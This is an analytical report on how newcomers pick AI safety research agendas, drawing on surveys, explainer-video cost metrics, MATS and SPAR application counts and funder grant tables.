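The way organisers circulate a survey affects the answers. In 2021 AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, spread a questionnaire as widely as it could. The survey's organiser, commenting on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, estimated from the timing of replies that half the respondents came from Miles's audience. Using that sample to measure Miles's influence would have greatly overstated it.

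The same problem affects the EA Survey less severely. Without the people who reached the survey through 80,000 Hours, the share who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours falls from 16% to about 12%. For one of its own user surveys, 80,000 Hours personally messaged people its programmes had affected. Many respondents missed the question about how they had first heard of 80,000 Hours, possibly because of a fault in the form.

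People also have to give a single answer about a long process, often years later. Some EA Survey respondents who named a friend added that the friend had sent them to 80,000 Hours. Self-assessments can change even during a five-week course. At the end of ARENA, a significant minority of participants thought they had underestimated their skills at the start, and two thought they had overestimated them.

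The most serious gap in surveys of entrants is that they leave out people who never entered. Suppose 1,000 students watch an explainer and 1,000 similar students don't. Twenty of the viewers enter AI safety, as do ten of the others. A survey of these 30 entrants would find that two thirds had seen the video, and all 20 viewers might sincerely credit it. But about ten of those 20 would have entered anyway, so the video brought in only about ten.

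BlueDot tried to allow for this by using the career plans participants gave before its 2022 alignment course. By 2024, 123 graduates were working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. BlueDot estimated that 20 of them would not have been doing so without the course, and that the course had helped the other 85 newcomers but they would have been doing so anyway. If the same ratio applied to people who credit a video, about four in five would be in the field without it.

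*Analysis of AI Safety surveys* describes Vael Gates's interviews about safety with nearly 100 AI researchers from outside the field. Only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Some thought the problem important but felt unqualified to work on it, or wanted more literature on it first. Publicity could help the researchers who had never heard of alignment, but those who felt unqualified needed training.

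### Putting a price on viewing time

Video producers know how many people watched and for how long. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, used such figures to compare AI safety channels in the way that the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health charities. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute:

views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. A person chosen at random from the world's population scores 1, and people with more influence or talent score higher. Qf is the fidelity of the message, meaning how well the video conveys something important, with Miles's average video set at 1. Qm ranges from −1 to 1, depending on how much the person using the formula agrees with the message.

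A 30-minute video with a million views would get 9.9 million viewer minutes if people watched 33% of it on average. Multiplying by the adjustment factors Qa = 4, Qf = 0.5 and Qm = 1 gives 19.8 million adjusted minutes, or 198 per dollar if the video cost $100,000. Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels achieved between 150 and 300. Paying people the average global income to watch would buy about 10 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and YouTube advertising about 8.

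Creators quickly disputed the inputs. Abramovitch had put Miles's costs at $1 million over ten years, including unpaid time, and his viewing time at about 32 million minutes. Miles replied that his grants totaled only about $300,000. He also pointed out that the estimate omitted his appearances on the channel Computerphile, which brought his total viewing time to between 121 and 144 million minutes. By his reckoning, the estimate understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8. Part of that gap comes from a disagreement about whether to count unpaid work as a cost, but most of it comes from the missing viewing time.

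The estimate of audience quality is also partly circular. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, most of them at a San Francisco workspace and a social event, which AI safety YouTubers they knew. Everyone mentioned Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Miles's audience therefore got a score of 12, compared with 4 for Rational Animations. The creator Michaël Trazzi objected that people think of Miles first because he was the earliest. Abramovitch also sampled people already close to the field, so he could not tell how many of Miles's other viewers had taken no action.

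The ranking depends heavily on the unit. When one commenter counted views per dollar instead of minutes, Trazzi's short TikTok clips came first with 217 and Miles's channel came seventh with 7. Counting minutes makes sense if the hundredth minute is worth nearly as much as the first. Abramovitch defended that assumption by asking whether anyone had acted on a one-minute clip. Drew Spartz, who runs one of the channels, added that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short video. But advertisers want sales, whereas a student may need only one minute to learn that a field exists.

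Another commenter compared counting viewer minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Some creators have measured responses more directly. A video by the channel Siliconversations that urged viewers to email their political representatives produced about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, which promotes media coverage of AI risk, reported that 22% of people surveyed had lastingly changed their minds about whether AI threatens human existence. Neither result shows how many viewers began research. Even so, Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* promotes a three-month programme for 20 people by citing a figure of about 120 viewer minutes per dollar.

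In a December review of two long videos, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported that the first, about a scenario called AI 2027, had 8.9 million views and cost $0.11 per hour watched, including staff time. The second, about the chatbot Grok, had 2.7 million views and cost $0.39 per hour. The team valued an hour of viewing at between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent reading its website, so the first video cost between $0.33 and $33 for the equivalent of an hour's reading. The team had no good data on who was watching or whether viewers changed their behaviour.

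Results from advertising give a reason to doubt that reaching more people recruits more of them. 80,000 Hours spent $4.8 million over two and a half years on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, then cut back in 2025 because the advertisements weren't attracting its most promising users cheaply enough. BlueDot's LinkedIn advertisements in March 2024 produced no strong participants, although Jones reported that early figures for the next round looked at least ten times better per dollar. Popular explainers may recruit better than advertisements because people choose to watch them.

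Most of these channels explain why AI might be dangerous, so a successful video could bring people into any safety agenda, not just interpretability. Hinton's Nobel Prize could have had the same effect. Funders seem to have valued this general reach. Rational Animations received about $4.4 million in grants and spent more than all the other channels in the comparison combined.

### Explainers that get people started

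Some explainers do favour one agenda, because readers can use them to start research on it. From 2020 the online journal Distill published a series of interactive articles on "circuits", groups of connected neurons that together do a recognisable job. In one example, an image-recognition network detected cars by looking for windows above and wheels below. Readers could inspect the neurons, and the articles presented the work as a new kind of science with plenty left to discover. Cammarata, whose blog post caused a stir in 2026, was one of the writers.

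Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, did the most to turn this interest into a training route. He wrote tutorials, published a list of 200 open problems graded by difficulty, and created TransformerLens, a software library for examining the internal computations of language models. With it, a beginner can run a real experiment in an afternoon:

1. Give GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the words "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It usually continues with "Mary".
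2. Change the second "John" to "Mary", so that the model now tends to answer "John".
3. Copy the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and check whether the answer moves back towards "Mary".
4. Repeat this for every component to find which parts of the network carry the information about who receives the drink.

GPT-2 runs on an ordinary laptop, and a student can get results within minutes. Nanda makes use of this when selecting MATS fellows. In 2025 he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem and gave them suggestions. Of the eight fellows in an earlier round, five had little or no experience with interpretability. Nanda says that some rejected applicants enjoyed the task so much that they decided on a research career.

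ARENA teaches the same experiment and library in its interpretability week. ARENA says its early exercises drew on Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum and on a bootcamp run by the safety organisation Redwood Research. Hilton later became one of the sceptics about Cammarata's post. The latest course spends a week each on interpretability and evaluations, and the evaluations week includes new material on AI control.

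The ARENA survey comes closest of these surveys to measuring preferences between research agendas. Nine participants liked the interpretability week best and only one preferred evaluations, although evaluations was easier. Participants thought they could have learned the evaluations material alone in 1.3 weeks, compared with 2.4 for interpretability, and they finished more confident in it (7.3 out of 10, compared with 6.3). They complained that the evaluations exercises were less polished and took longer to show whether they were on the right track, so they might have liked evaluations more with better exercises.

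Liking one week of ARENA best does not mean that a participant will choose a career in that week's topic. Eighteen of the 26 said their career goals had shifted at least partly, but ARENA did not report which agendas they moved towards. The sample is small and highly selected, and eight participants had already worked or done research in AI safety. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* announced a survey that would have related people's first exposure to AI safety to the arguments they now found convincing, but the planned comparisons did not include their choice of agenda.

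The surveys of first contact therefore tell us only a limited amount about how people choose research agendas. If most people enter the field because of a general recommendation, many probably know little about the agendas until a course or a mentor introduces them. That introduction could influence their choice more than any magazine article.

### Was interpretability famous, or just cheap to start?

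Students may have chosen interpretability mainly because they could start with a laptop and a small public model. Other agendas can be harder to start on. To test debate as a way of supervising AI, a researcher needs models that argue well and often human judges. Control experiments need a model capable enough to attempt sabotage convincingly. Evaluators can rent access to the strongest models, but this gets expensive, and a beginner may struggle to tell a good test from a bad one.

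The order of events favours this explanation over the breakthrough label. The Distill articles, TransformerLens and Nanda's problem list had all appeared by early 2023. After its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to move away from "such a large interpretability dominance" in its research. The students already working on interpretability by then can't have been responding to a breakthrough list published in 2026. They could still have been responding to interpretability's reputation among researchers, which the Distill articles raised while also making the work easier to start. A fellowship with many interpretability mentors will also produce many interpretability fellows, whatever students would have preferred.

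Low cost can't fully explain interpretability's appeal, because theory costs even less. A theorist needs only pen and paper, but may work for months without knowing whether an idea is any good. The ARENA results on evaluations support this, since participants preferred the harder subject with the better exercises. If ease of entry drew people to interpretability, quick feedback was probably as important as cheap equipment.

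Easier entry and publicity can also work together, since a tutorial helps only those who find it. In the AI Safety Support survey, academics were much more interested than people in industry in reading lists, overviews and project ideas, which Nanda's tutorials and problem list provide. The organiser also recalled that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted help that already existed but that they didn't know about. A magazine feature could lead such people to a tutorial and bring in researchers that neither would have attracted alone.

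If people choose interpretability for its fame, more publicity for control might correct the imbalance, but if they choose it because it is easy to start, control researchers would do better to write good exercises. ARENA's new control material was well received in 2026, and participants' most common requests for additions included scalable oversight and deeper coverage of control.

Getting started is also becoming easier. ARENA participants' estimates of how long they would need to learn the interpretability material on their own fell from 3.5 weeks to 3.2 and then 2.4 over three successive courses. The latest group had more academic experience, which may explain part of the fall, but AI coding assistants have also made it easier to teach oneself. These assistants help beginners in other research agendas too. If interpretability attracted newcomers mainly because it was easy to start, its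 lead among them should shrink as other agendas become easier, even as its fame grows.

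## Fellowship applications by research agenda

Research fellowship applications are better evidence of what newcomers want to do than enjoyment of ARENA's interpretability week. Applicants have to decide whose work to join, while ARENA's participants could enjoy that week without giving up anything else. MATS has the most detailed public figures, covering both how many people want to work on each research agenda and how many places MATS gives it. These two numbers can move in opposite directions.

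### Mentors first, fellows second

MATS chooses its mentors, decides how many fellows each can take, and only then lets the mentors choose their fellows. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues explained why in their review of the winter 2023–24 programme. The number of fellows MATS can afford depends partly on how enthusiastic its funders are about that round's mentors. MATS also believes mentors are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects.

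To assess a potential mentor, MATS's executives ask how much the person's agenda would reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts think of it, and whether it could lead to a new approach if existing ones fail. They also ask what the mentor would do without MATS's support and how that support would affect the wider field. MATS had about 60 fellows at the time, and the executives estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. They recognised that they might unintentionally steer the field by backing too many mentors with one style of research.

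This resembles the marginal-value reasoning in the economic models. Rocket and colleagues noted that the value of an extra mentor depends on who else is in the programme. Because money was short, the executives gave each place to the mentor for whom one more fellow would add the most. A new mentor might get a first fellow after an experienced mentor's fourth but before their eighth.

MATS later brought in outside advisers. *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 prospective mentors asked for a total of 223 fellows for winter 2024–25, when MATS expected to have 80 places. Twelve advisers from safety non-profits, AI companies, think tanks and funders rated the prospective mentors out of 10. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, then chose some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse. By January 2026 it was consulting between 20 and 40 advisers, co-executive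 director Ryan Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*.

A surge of applicants therefore can't by itself increase interpretability's share of places. A breakthrough label could gradually increase that share if it encouraged more interpretability researchers to become mentors or made funders more willing to pay for those mentors' fellows.

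In winter 2023–24, MATS accepted 15% of its 429 applicants, but acceptance rates ranged from 2.6% to 33% depending on the mentor.

### How interpretability's share fell

Interpretability accounted for 44% of fellows' research in that winter programme, compared with 18% for evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and 17% for oversight and control. Rocket and colleagues also reported that interpretability of any kind featured in 52% of the fellows' final presentations, and that mechanistic interpretability in particular featured in 37% of their talks. The 52% figure is probably higher than 44% because a project can feature interpretability without being mainly about it. The 37% figure is lower because it leaves out other kinds of interpretability.

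MATS concluded that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and decided to give more of its places to evaluations, scalable oversight and control. For summer 2024, it planned to reduce interpretability to 35% of fellows' research and raise oversight and control to 27%. In the following winter's selection, it accepted a smaller share of mentor applicants working on interpretability than of those working on evaluations, oversight and control, which it describes as a deliberate rebalancing.

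In the January 2026 interview, Kidd said interpretability made up about 26% of the current programme, just behind evaluations at 27%. The host had asked how many mentors worked in each area, so Kidd may have been counting mentors rather than fellows. An area's share of mentors can differ greatly from its share of fellows, because some mentors take many more fellows than others. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda was one of 23 mentors (4%) but took 10 of the 63 fellows (16%).

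The table below converts the shares into approximate numbers of people. MATS had about 90 fellows in summer 2024 and 98 in its *Summer 2025* programme, and it planned for 120 in summer 2026. The last row uses the range of 98 to 120 and assumes that Kidd's percentages apply to fellows.

| Programme | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control | All fellows | Interpretability fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
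| Winter 2023–24 | 44% | 18% | 17% | 63 | 28 |
| Summer 2024, planned | 35% | 17% | 27% | about 90 | about 32 |
| January 2026 | 26% | 27% | 18% | 98 to 120 | 25 to 31 |

Interpretability's share of MATS fellows fell by about two fifths, but the number of interpretability fellows barely changed, so the shift did not require any interpretability mentor to lose a place. MATS grew and gave nearly all the new places to other agendas, where the number of fellows rose from 35 to between 73 and 89.

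Interpretability's share of MATS places was already falling before the magazine's list appeared, so a further fall in 2027 won't show that the label failed. If the share stays at 26%, the label could have helped to stop the decline, but MATS may equally have decided that it had reached the right balance.

### What applicants wanted

MATS decided to cut interpretability's share even though applicants favored the field. In 2024, MATS looked at the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors, and interpretability was the most popular area in both groups. Demand among newcomers was already strong almost two years before the breakthrough label.

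Agenda-level figures for the summer 2026 round come from MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis dated 10 May and hosted outside the organisation's own website. Applicants went through three stages:

1. They described their background and motivation and chose one or more broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. A language model screened out people who were clearly unsuitable.
2. Software scored the remaining applications, and most of those with low scores went no further.
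3. The others chose which streams to apply to. Mentors reviewed the applications and ranked the people they wanted.

MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* lists 2,203 applicants, of whom mentors ranked 189. MATS made offers to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

The next table shows how many people applied to at least one stream in each of the three main areas. The counts come from MATS's *A6 — Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, and the number of people per stream is the number of people divided by the number of streams in each area.

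| Area | Streams | People who applied | People per stream | Ranked by a mentor | Share ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 76 | 41 | 6.8% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11 | 699 | 64 | 60 | 8.6% |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 48 | 59 | 9.4% |

Interpretability attracted the fewest applicants in total but the most per stream. Mentors in all three areas ranked about five applicants per stream, so interpretability applicants had a lower chance of success mainly because there were more of them per stream.

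According to the models of credit, crowding like this should push some people towards a less popular agenda. An applicant who cared only about getting into MATS would have done better to apply for control. But if the true acceptance rates were equal, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one between 6.8% and 9.4% about one time in eleven. Few applicants could have known the odds in advance.

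The MATS figures for 2024 and 2026 measure different things, so they don't show that evaluations overtook interpretability between those years. In 2024 MATS recorded what people said interested them. In 2026 it recorded which streams they applied to, and it offered 11 streams on dangerous capabilities but only 8 on interpretability. If it had offered 11 on interpretability, more people would probably have found one they liked.

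Applicants' interests also depend on what a programme advertises. A commenter on the winter 2023–24 review argued that MATS fellows' interests partly reflected the programme's choice of mentors and its selection process. People who want to work on debate may not apply to a fellowship that has no debate mentor, and would then not be counted among its applicants.

### What the counts leave out

Applicants could choose as many streams as they liked, so the number of people per stream is not the number of applications each mentor received. MATS's *B9 — Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* shows that 219 people applied to one or two streams, while 82 applied to 20 or more. On average, applicants chose about eight.

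The order of the three areas could change depending on how many streams each applicant chose. If each interpretability applicant chose two of the eight interpretability streams, and each control applicant chose four of the 13 control streams, a typical interpretability mentor would have about 151 applications to read and a typical control mentor about 193. The published counts don't show how many streams people chose within each area, so it isn't possible to tell from them which mentors had the most applications to read.

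The areas also overlap. Hundreds of people must have applied in more than one, and the analysis counts one stream, Shard, under both interpretability and control. The table counts a person who applied to every area once in each row, even though their applications show no preference among the areas.

First choices would be a better measure. Applicants could rank streams by preference, and MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* compares those rankings with the places people accepted. Of 108 people who accepted an offer, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three. Eighteen joined a stream they hadn't ranked, in many cases because they hadn't submitted a ranking. These figures aren't broken down by research agenda, but they show that fellows often don't join the stream they most wanted.

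The largest omission from the counts is Nanda's stream, which runs its own selection process. DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), an announcement sent to a mailing list for researchers in discrete mathematics and algorithms, offered about 32 places in a five-week online trial, after which some participants would continue to the full programme. Including his applicants would make interpretability look more popular, perhaps by a wide margin.

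According to MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, 23 of Nanda's trainees were also in the main applicant pool, and mentors ranked 13 of them. Software had scored 14 of the 23 too low for the final stage, but mentors still ranked eight of those 14. It is unclear whether Nanda or other mentors did the ranking. Arthur Conmy, who runs another interpretability stream, planned to interview people from Nanda's trial whom Nanda could not take.

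The software scoring also hides many applicants' preferences. Nearly 1,200 people passed the first screen but not the second, so they never reached the final stage, where applicants chose a stream. If a popular explainer attracted many enthusiastic beginners, most of them might be rejected at the second screen, and the count of interpretability applicants would hardly change.

The number of people who reached the final stage is uncertain because one page of the analysis gives 804 and another gives 1,059. The share who applied to an interpretability stream could therefore be 75% or 57%. Some written conclusions also contradict the tables beside them. According to the text, for example, control mentors strongly penalized mathematical skill, but the table shows a small preference for it. The counts are more useful than the commentary, but they also need checking against MATS's own records.

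A stream's label is only a rough guide to its research. Nanda describes his approach as pragmatic, and his fellows may study a model's internal computations or just read and edit its chain of thought if that answers the question. As in the magazine's entry, some work called interpretability doesn't examine the network's internals.

### Testing the timing

For the label to explain a change in applications, people must have had time to see it before they applied. These were the main dates:

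- 16 December 2025: MATS opens general applications for summer 2026.
- 23 December 2025: Applications to Nanda's stream close.
- 12 January 2026: MIT Technology Review publishes its list. Nanda's decisions are due at about the same time.
- 18 January 2026: General applications close.
- Late January to March 2026: Applicants who advance go through further evaluations.
- 7 June 2026: Applications close for MATS's first autumn programme.
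- 6 September 2026: Applications close for winter 2027.

Nanda's applicants could not have been responding to the label. Other applicants had six days, enough time for a reader of the magazine to complete the general application, which took only an hour or two. But people usually need months to go from reading about a topic to being ready for a research fellowship, so nearly all the people who applied for summer 2026 must have had other reasons.

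Applicants chose their streams later, in the third stage, after general applications had closed, so the 604 people who applied to interpretability streams probably chose them a few weeks after the label appeared. The label could in principle have diverted some of them from control, but they were unlikely to be easily swayed, because they had already decided to work on AI safety and could read each mentor's description of the research before choosing. Anyone newly curious about interpretability could also add a stream without dropping another.

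The summer 2026 counts are therefore best treated as a baseline. They show strong demand for interpretability among applicants, most of whom had decided to apply before the label appeared. Determining whether that demand was rising would require counts from earlier rounds.

The autumn 2026 and winter 2027 rounds are the first in which every applicant could have seen the list months before applying. MATS has published the terms of both programmes but apparently no application counts by research agenda. It used to sort its programme into areas such as interpretability, evaluations, and oversight and control. By January 2026, as Kidd explained in the interview, it had replaced these with tracks based on the kind of work involved, and most interpretability now falls under empirical research together with evaluations and control. Application counts for the empirical track would therefore not show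 how many applicants wanted to work on each of these areas.

For autumn 2026, MATS moved from two programmes a year to three and added tracks for biosecurity and for people who want to found organisations. For winter 2027, it raised the monthly stipend from $5,000 to $6,400 and doubled the maximum computing budget for technical fellows to $16,000 a month. The larger computing budget might help agendas that need powerful models, such as control, more than interpretability projects that run on a laptop.

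Jin and colleagues' results imply a rise of 3% in the first year, which would add only about 18 people to the 604. Even counts by agenda would probably not reveal an effect that small. MATS could detect a rise of 20% or more, but would still have to allow for the number of interpretability streams it offered that round.

The winter 2027 round could provide better data than earlier rounds because MATS now asks empirical applicants who advance to rank the streams they want to join. It uses both their rankings and the mentors' to decide offers. If MATS published the share of first choices that went to interpretability, readers could see how often these applicants preferred it when they had to rank streams.

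### Why total applications rose

MATS's total number of applications jumped just as the label appeared, which makes it tempting to connect the two. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists these completed applications:

| Programme | Completed applications | Change from the same season a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | – |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | – |
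| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | +48% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |

Total applications in the latest summer round were 52% higher than in the previous summer, not much more than the 48% growth in winter applications shortly before. The label appeared too late to explain either increase. The total was 71% higher than in the preceding winter round, but summer programmes usually attract more people than winter ones, probably because many students are free only in the summer.

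MATS also made it easier to apply. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, applicants for winter 2026 had to submit the general form and at least one application to a particular stream. For summer 2026, they could submit the general form first and apply to particular streams only if they advanced. This would have been much less daunting for someone who was curious but unsure.

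The change in procedure may account for almost all of the apparent growth between the two summers. MATS says it accepted 4.3% of first-stage applicants in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. With 98 fellows, that works out to about 2,280 first-stage applicants and 1,400 who finished. The table's figure for that summer, 1,454, is close to the number who finished. Its figure for summer 2026, 2,210, includes everyone who completed the general application, even if they never reached the final stage. Comparing first-stage applicants in both years might therefore show no growth.

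If some of the growth was real, many other things could explain it. MATS offered more places than ever and paid to advertise the summer programme on the podcast that interviewed Kidd. The host also encouraged listeners to apply by the 18 January deadline. AI was constantly in the news. None of these would have favoured interpretability over other agendas, and the totals can't show whether interpretability benefited more than the rest.

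The next totals will be hard to compare with these. People who used to wait for the summer can now apply in the autumn, which spreads similar demand over more rounds. The general application for winter 2027 also takes longer than the summer 2026 one. It asks for at least two long answers and includes a 20-minute reasoning test, so some people who would have completed the earlier form may give up. A fall in applications would therefore be weak evidence that interest is fading, just as the 2026 jump was weak evidence that it was growing.

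### Projects in other programmes

SPAR, the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, pairs newcomers with mentors for three months of part-time remote work. For spring 2026, mentors offered more than 130 projects, in what SPAR described as the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship to date. Eighteen were on mechanistic interpretability, at most 14% of the total. About 58 were in a combined category for alignment, evaluations and control, about 45 in policy and governance, and about 21 in security.

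That is much lower than interpretability's 26% at MATS, partly because SPAR covers a wider range of subjects, including biosecurity, philosophy and the welfare of AI systems. Mechanistic interpretability makes up about a fifth of the projects in SPAR's three technical categories, though this is approximate because some projects appear in more than one category. Kidd's 26% may also include kinds of interpretability that SPAR would list elsewhere.

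SPAR had already drawn up its list of projects when it closed applications on 14 January, two days after the label appeared. The list had grown by about half since the previous autumn, although SPAR had not lowered its standard for mentors. More researchers were evidently willing to supervise newcomers, and most of the projects they offered were not about interpretability. As at MATS, the number of projects doesn't show how many people wanted each one, so the eighteen interpretability projects could have attracted 50 applicants or 500.

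The Anthropic Fellows Program is especially relevant because most of the magazine's entry was about Anthropic's work. Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, but it gives no figures by research area. Mentors cover mechanistic interpretability, scalable oversight, control, security and the welfare of AI models. Fellows apply to the programme as a whole and choose a project after mentors pitch their ideas, so someone drawn to Anthropic by its interpretability research could end up working on control.

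The megastream, a large group of mentors at MATS, works in a similar way. Applicants can name preferred mentors, but they hear the project proposals only after the fellowship starts. They then have about a week to try projects before stating their preferences. A persuasive pitch in that first week may influence their choice more than anything they read before applying. A study that used only application forms would miss this later choice of research agenda.

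No comparable figures appear to be public for AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which newcomers join small research teams, or for doctoral admissions. Figures on doctoral admissions would be especially useful because a student who starts a PhD on interpretability usually commits several years to it, whereas a MATS fellow can switch agendas after three months.

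## Grants, investment and prize contests by research agenda

Most safety researchers outside the AI companies depend on grants, and MATS can take only as many fellows as its funders will pay for. If January's breakthrough label changed how funders divide their money, grant records should eventually show it. These records show fairly well who pays for safety research but much less well which agendas get the money, partly because funders usually record the organisation they paid and not what its staff work on.

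### Who pays for safety research

The fullest public list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which covers the period up to 1 November. Manifund, a website where donors can back projects in public, is one of the 13 funders listed. Many of the figures are Manifund's best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Takes general applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | No |
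| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | No |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | No |
| Astralis Foundation | – | $100 million | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Yes |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | No |
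| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | No |
| BlueDot Impact | almost nothing | $11 million | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | about $10 million | Yes |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2 million | $4 million | Yes |

These figures add up to about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Some of the expected giving is very uncertain. For example, the OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them.

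The funders are also less independent of each other than they appear in the table. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient's money. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he pledged about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons.

Totals for a single funder vary with what they include. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building the field. Manifund gets $409 million by adding up two of Coefficient's public grant lists, which omit some of its largest recent grants.

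Some money appears twice in the table because funders give money to each other. Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The Tactical Opportunities Fund gave about $2.8 million through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, about two fifths of Manifund's total. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August and planned to put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons and $0.9 million into its own successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Even if all of BlueDot's grants and all the transfers from these two funds are counted twice, the overlap is about $17 million, or 1% of the 2026 total.

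Double counting matters more in a breakdown by agenda because the sums are smaller. FAR.AI's *Grantmaking* describes the safety research organisation's programme for academics and independent researchers, funded with $12 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient). A database that recorded both Open Philanthropy's grant and the grants FAR.AI made with it would show $24 million.

Most of this money is not open to unsolicited proposals, which limits how much a label could change funding by inspiring researchers to apply. The last column of the table shows that six of these funders accept proposals without a special call. Manifund expects those six to give $142 million in 2026, about 8% of the total. Coefficient sometimes invites proposals on set topics, but usually finds grantees through its own research, and Macroscopic does not respond to most proposals. Even a large increase in interpretability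 proposals would therefore not redirect most of this money, unless the label also changed the minds of the funders' staff or donors.

### Evaluations in Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants

*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted in October 2024, estimates how Open Philanthropy's technical safety grants were divided by agenda. It counts $28 million in grants so far that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. That left about $9 million for interpretability, robustness, forecasting, training new researchers and everything else.

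The grants were sorted in a few hours, mostly by name, and the analysis includes a caveat that the sorting contains errors. But the main finding holds up. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* reports that the foundation's technical safety team spent roughly $25 million on better benchmarks for AI agents, more than the $19 million in the analysis.

The 68% is a much less reliable guide to how the foundation divided its money overall. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* attributes another count to the foundation, which puts its 2024 spending on technical safety at about $50 million. The $25 million for benchmarks would be half of that, but 15% of Coefficient's recent figure for 2024, $168 million, which also includes security and field-building.

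Most of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals on benchmarks. One call can change an agenda's share of funding for a year without any lasting change in the funder's preferences. The foundation said it was satisfied because the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks.

The analysis found that technical safety grants, excluding evaluations, fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. Even if the $19 million that evaluations received had all been diverted from other agendas, most of this $51 million fall must have had other causes. Coefficient also adds grants to its database months after making them, which makes the latest year's total look lower than it was.

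### The 2025 call for proposals

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals on a much wider range of technical work and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) describes 21 research areas. The foundation starred its favourites and marked others in which it would hold proposals to a high standard.

| Group of areas | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
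|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking and defending AI systems | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Other approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Model transparency, which includes most of the interpretability work, has a third of the areas but only one of the eight favourites, the practical use of methods that look inside a model. The foundation noted that such uses had so far been limited, and that researchers had found few cases where interpretability beat methods that treat the model as a black box. It also wanted researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders, the method that Heaven's feature later explained to the magazine's readers. So eleven months before the label, the field's largest funder was still interested in interpretability but wary of its most popular technique.

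The foundation acknowledged that its list favoured areas its own evaluators knew well. The list also shows only what the foundation invited, and the foundation does not appear to have published the awards by area. One traceable award is a $1.1 million grant to Redwood Research, which pioneered AI control, for work with outside researchers. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists the grant under the call. Open Philanthropy also ran a separate evaluations call for work on testing capabilities, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million.

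The $40 million was about a ninth of what Coefficient committed that year. Its staff awarded most of the rest outside this call, so even a full list of winners would show little of the foundation's portfolio.

### A newer count by agenda

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* covers many more funders, with data from 2005 to June 2026. Its 79 itemised grants total $764 million. Evaluations received $96.7 million of this, at face value 93 times the $1.04 million that went to interpretability.

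That ratio is close to meaningless. About $76 million of the evaluations money is the budgets of government bodies in Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union, which do more than run evaluations, and some of those budgets are multi-year plans. Another $9.2 million came from the AI Safety Fund, which is run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists recent projects that include monitors for scheming AI agents and oversight of networks of agents, which could equally count as control or scalable oversight. The count includes only $1.5 million for evaluations from Open Philanthropy, which says it spent $25 million on benchmarks in 2024 alone.

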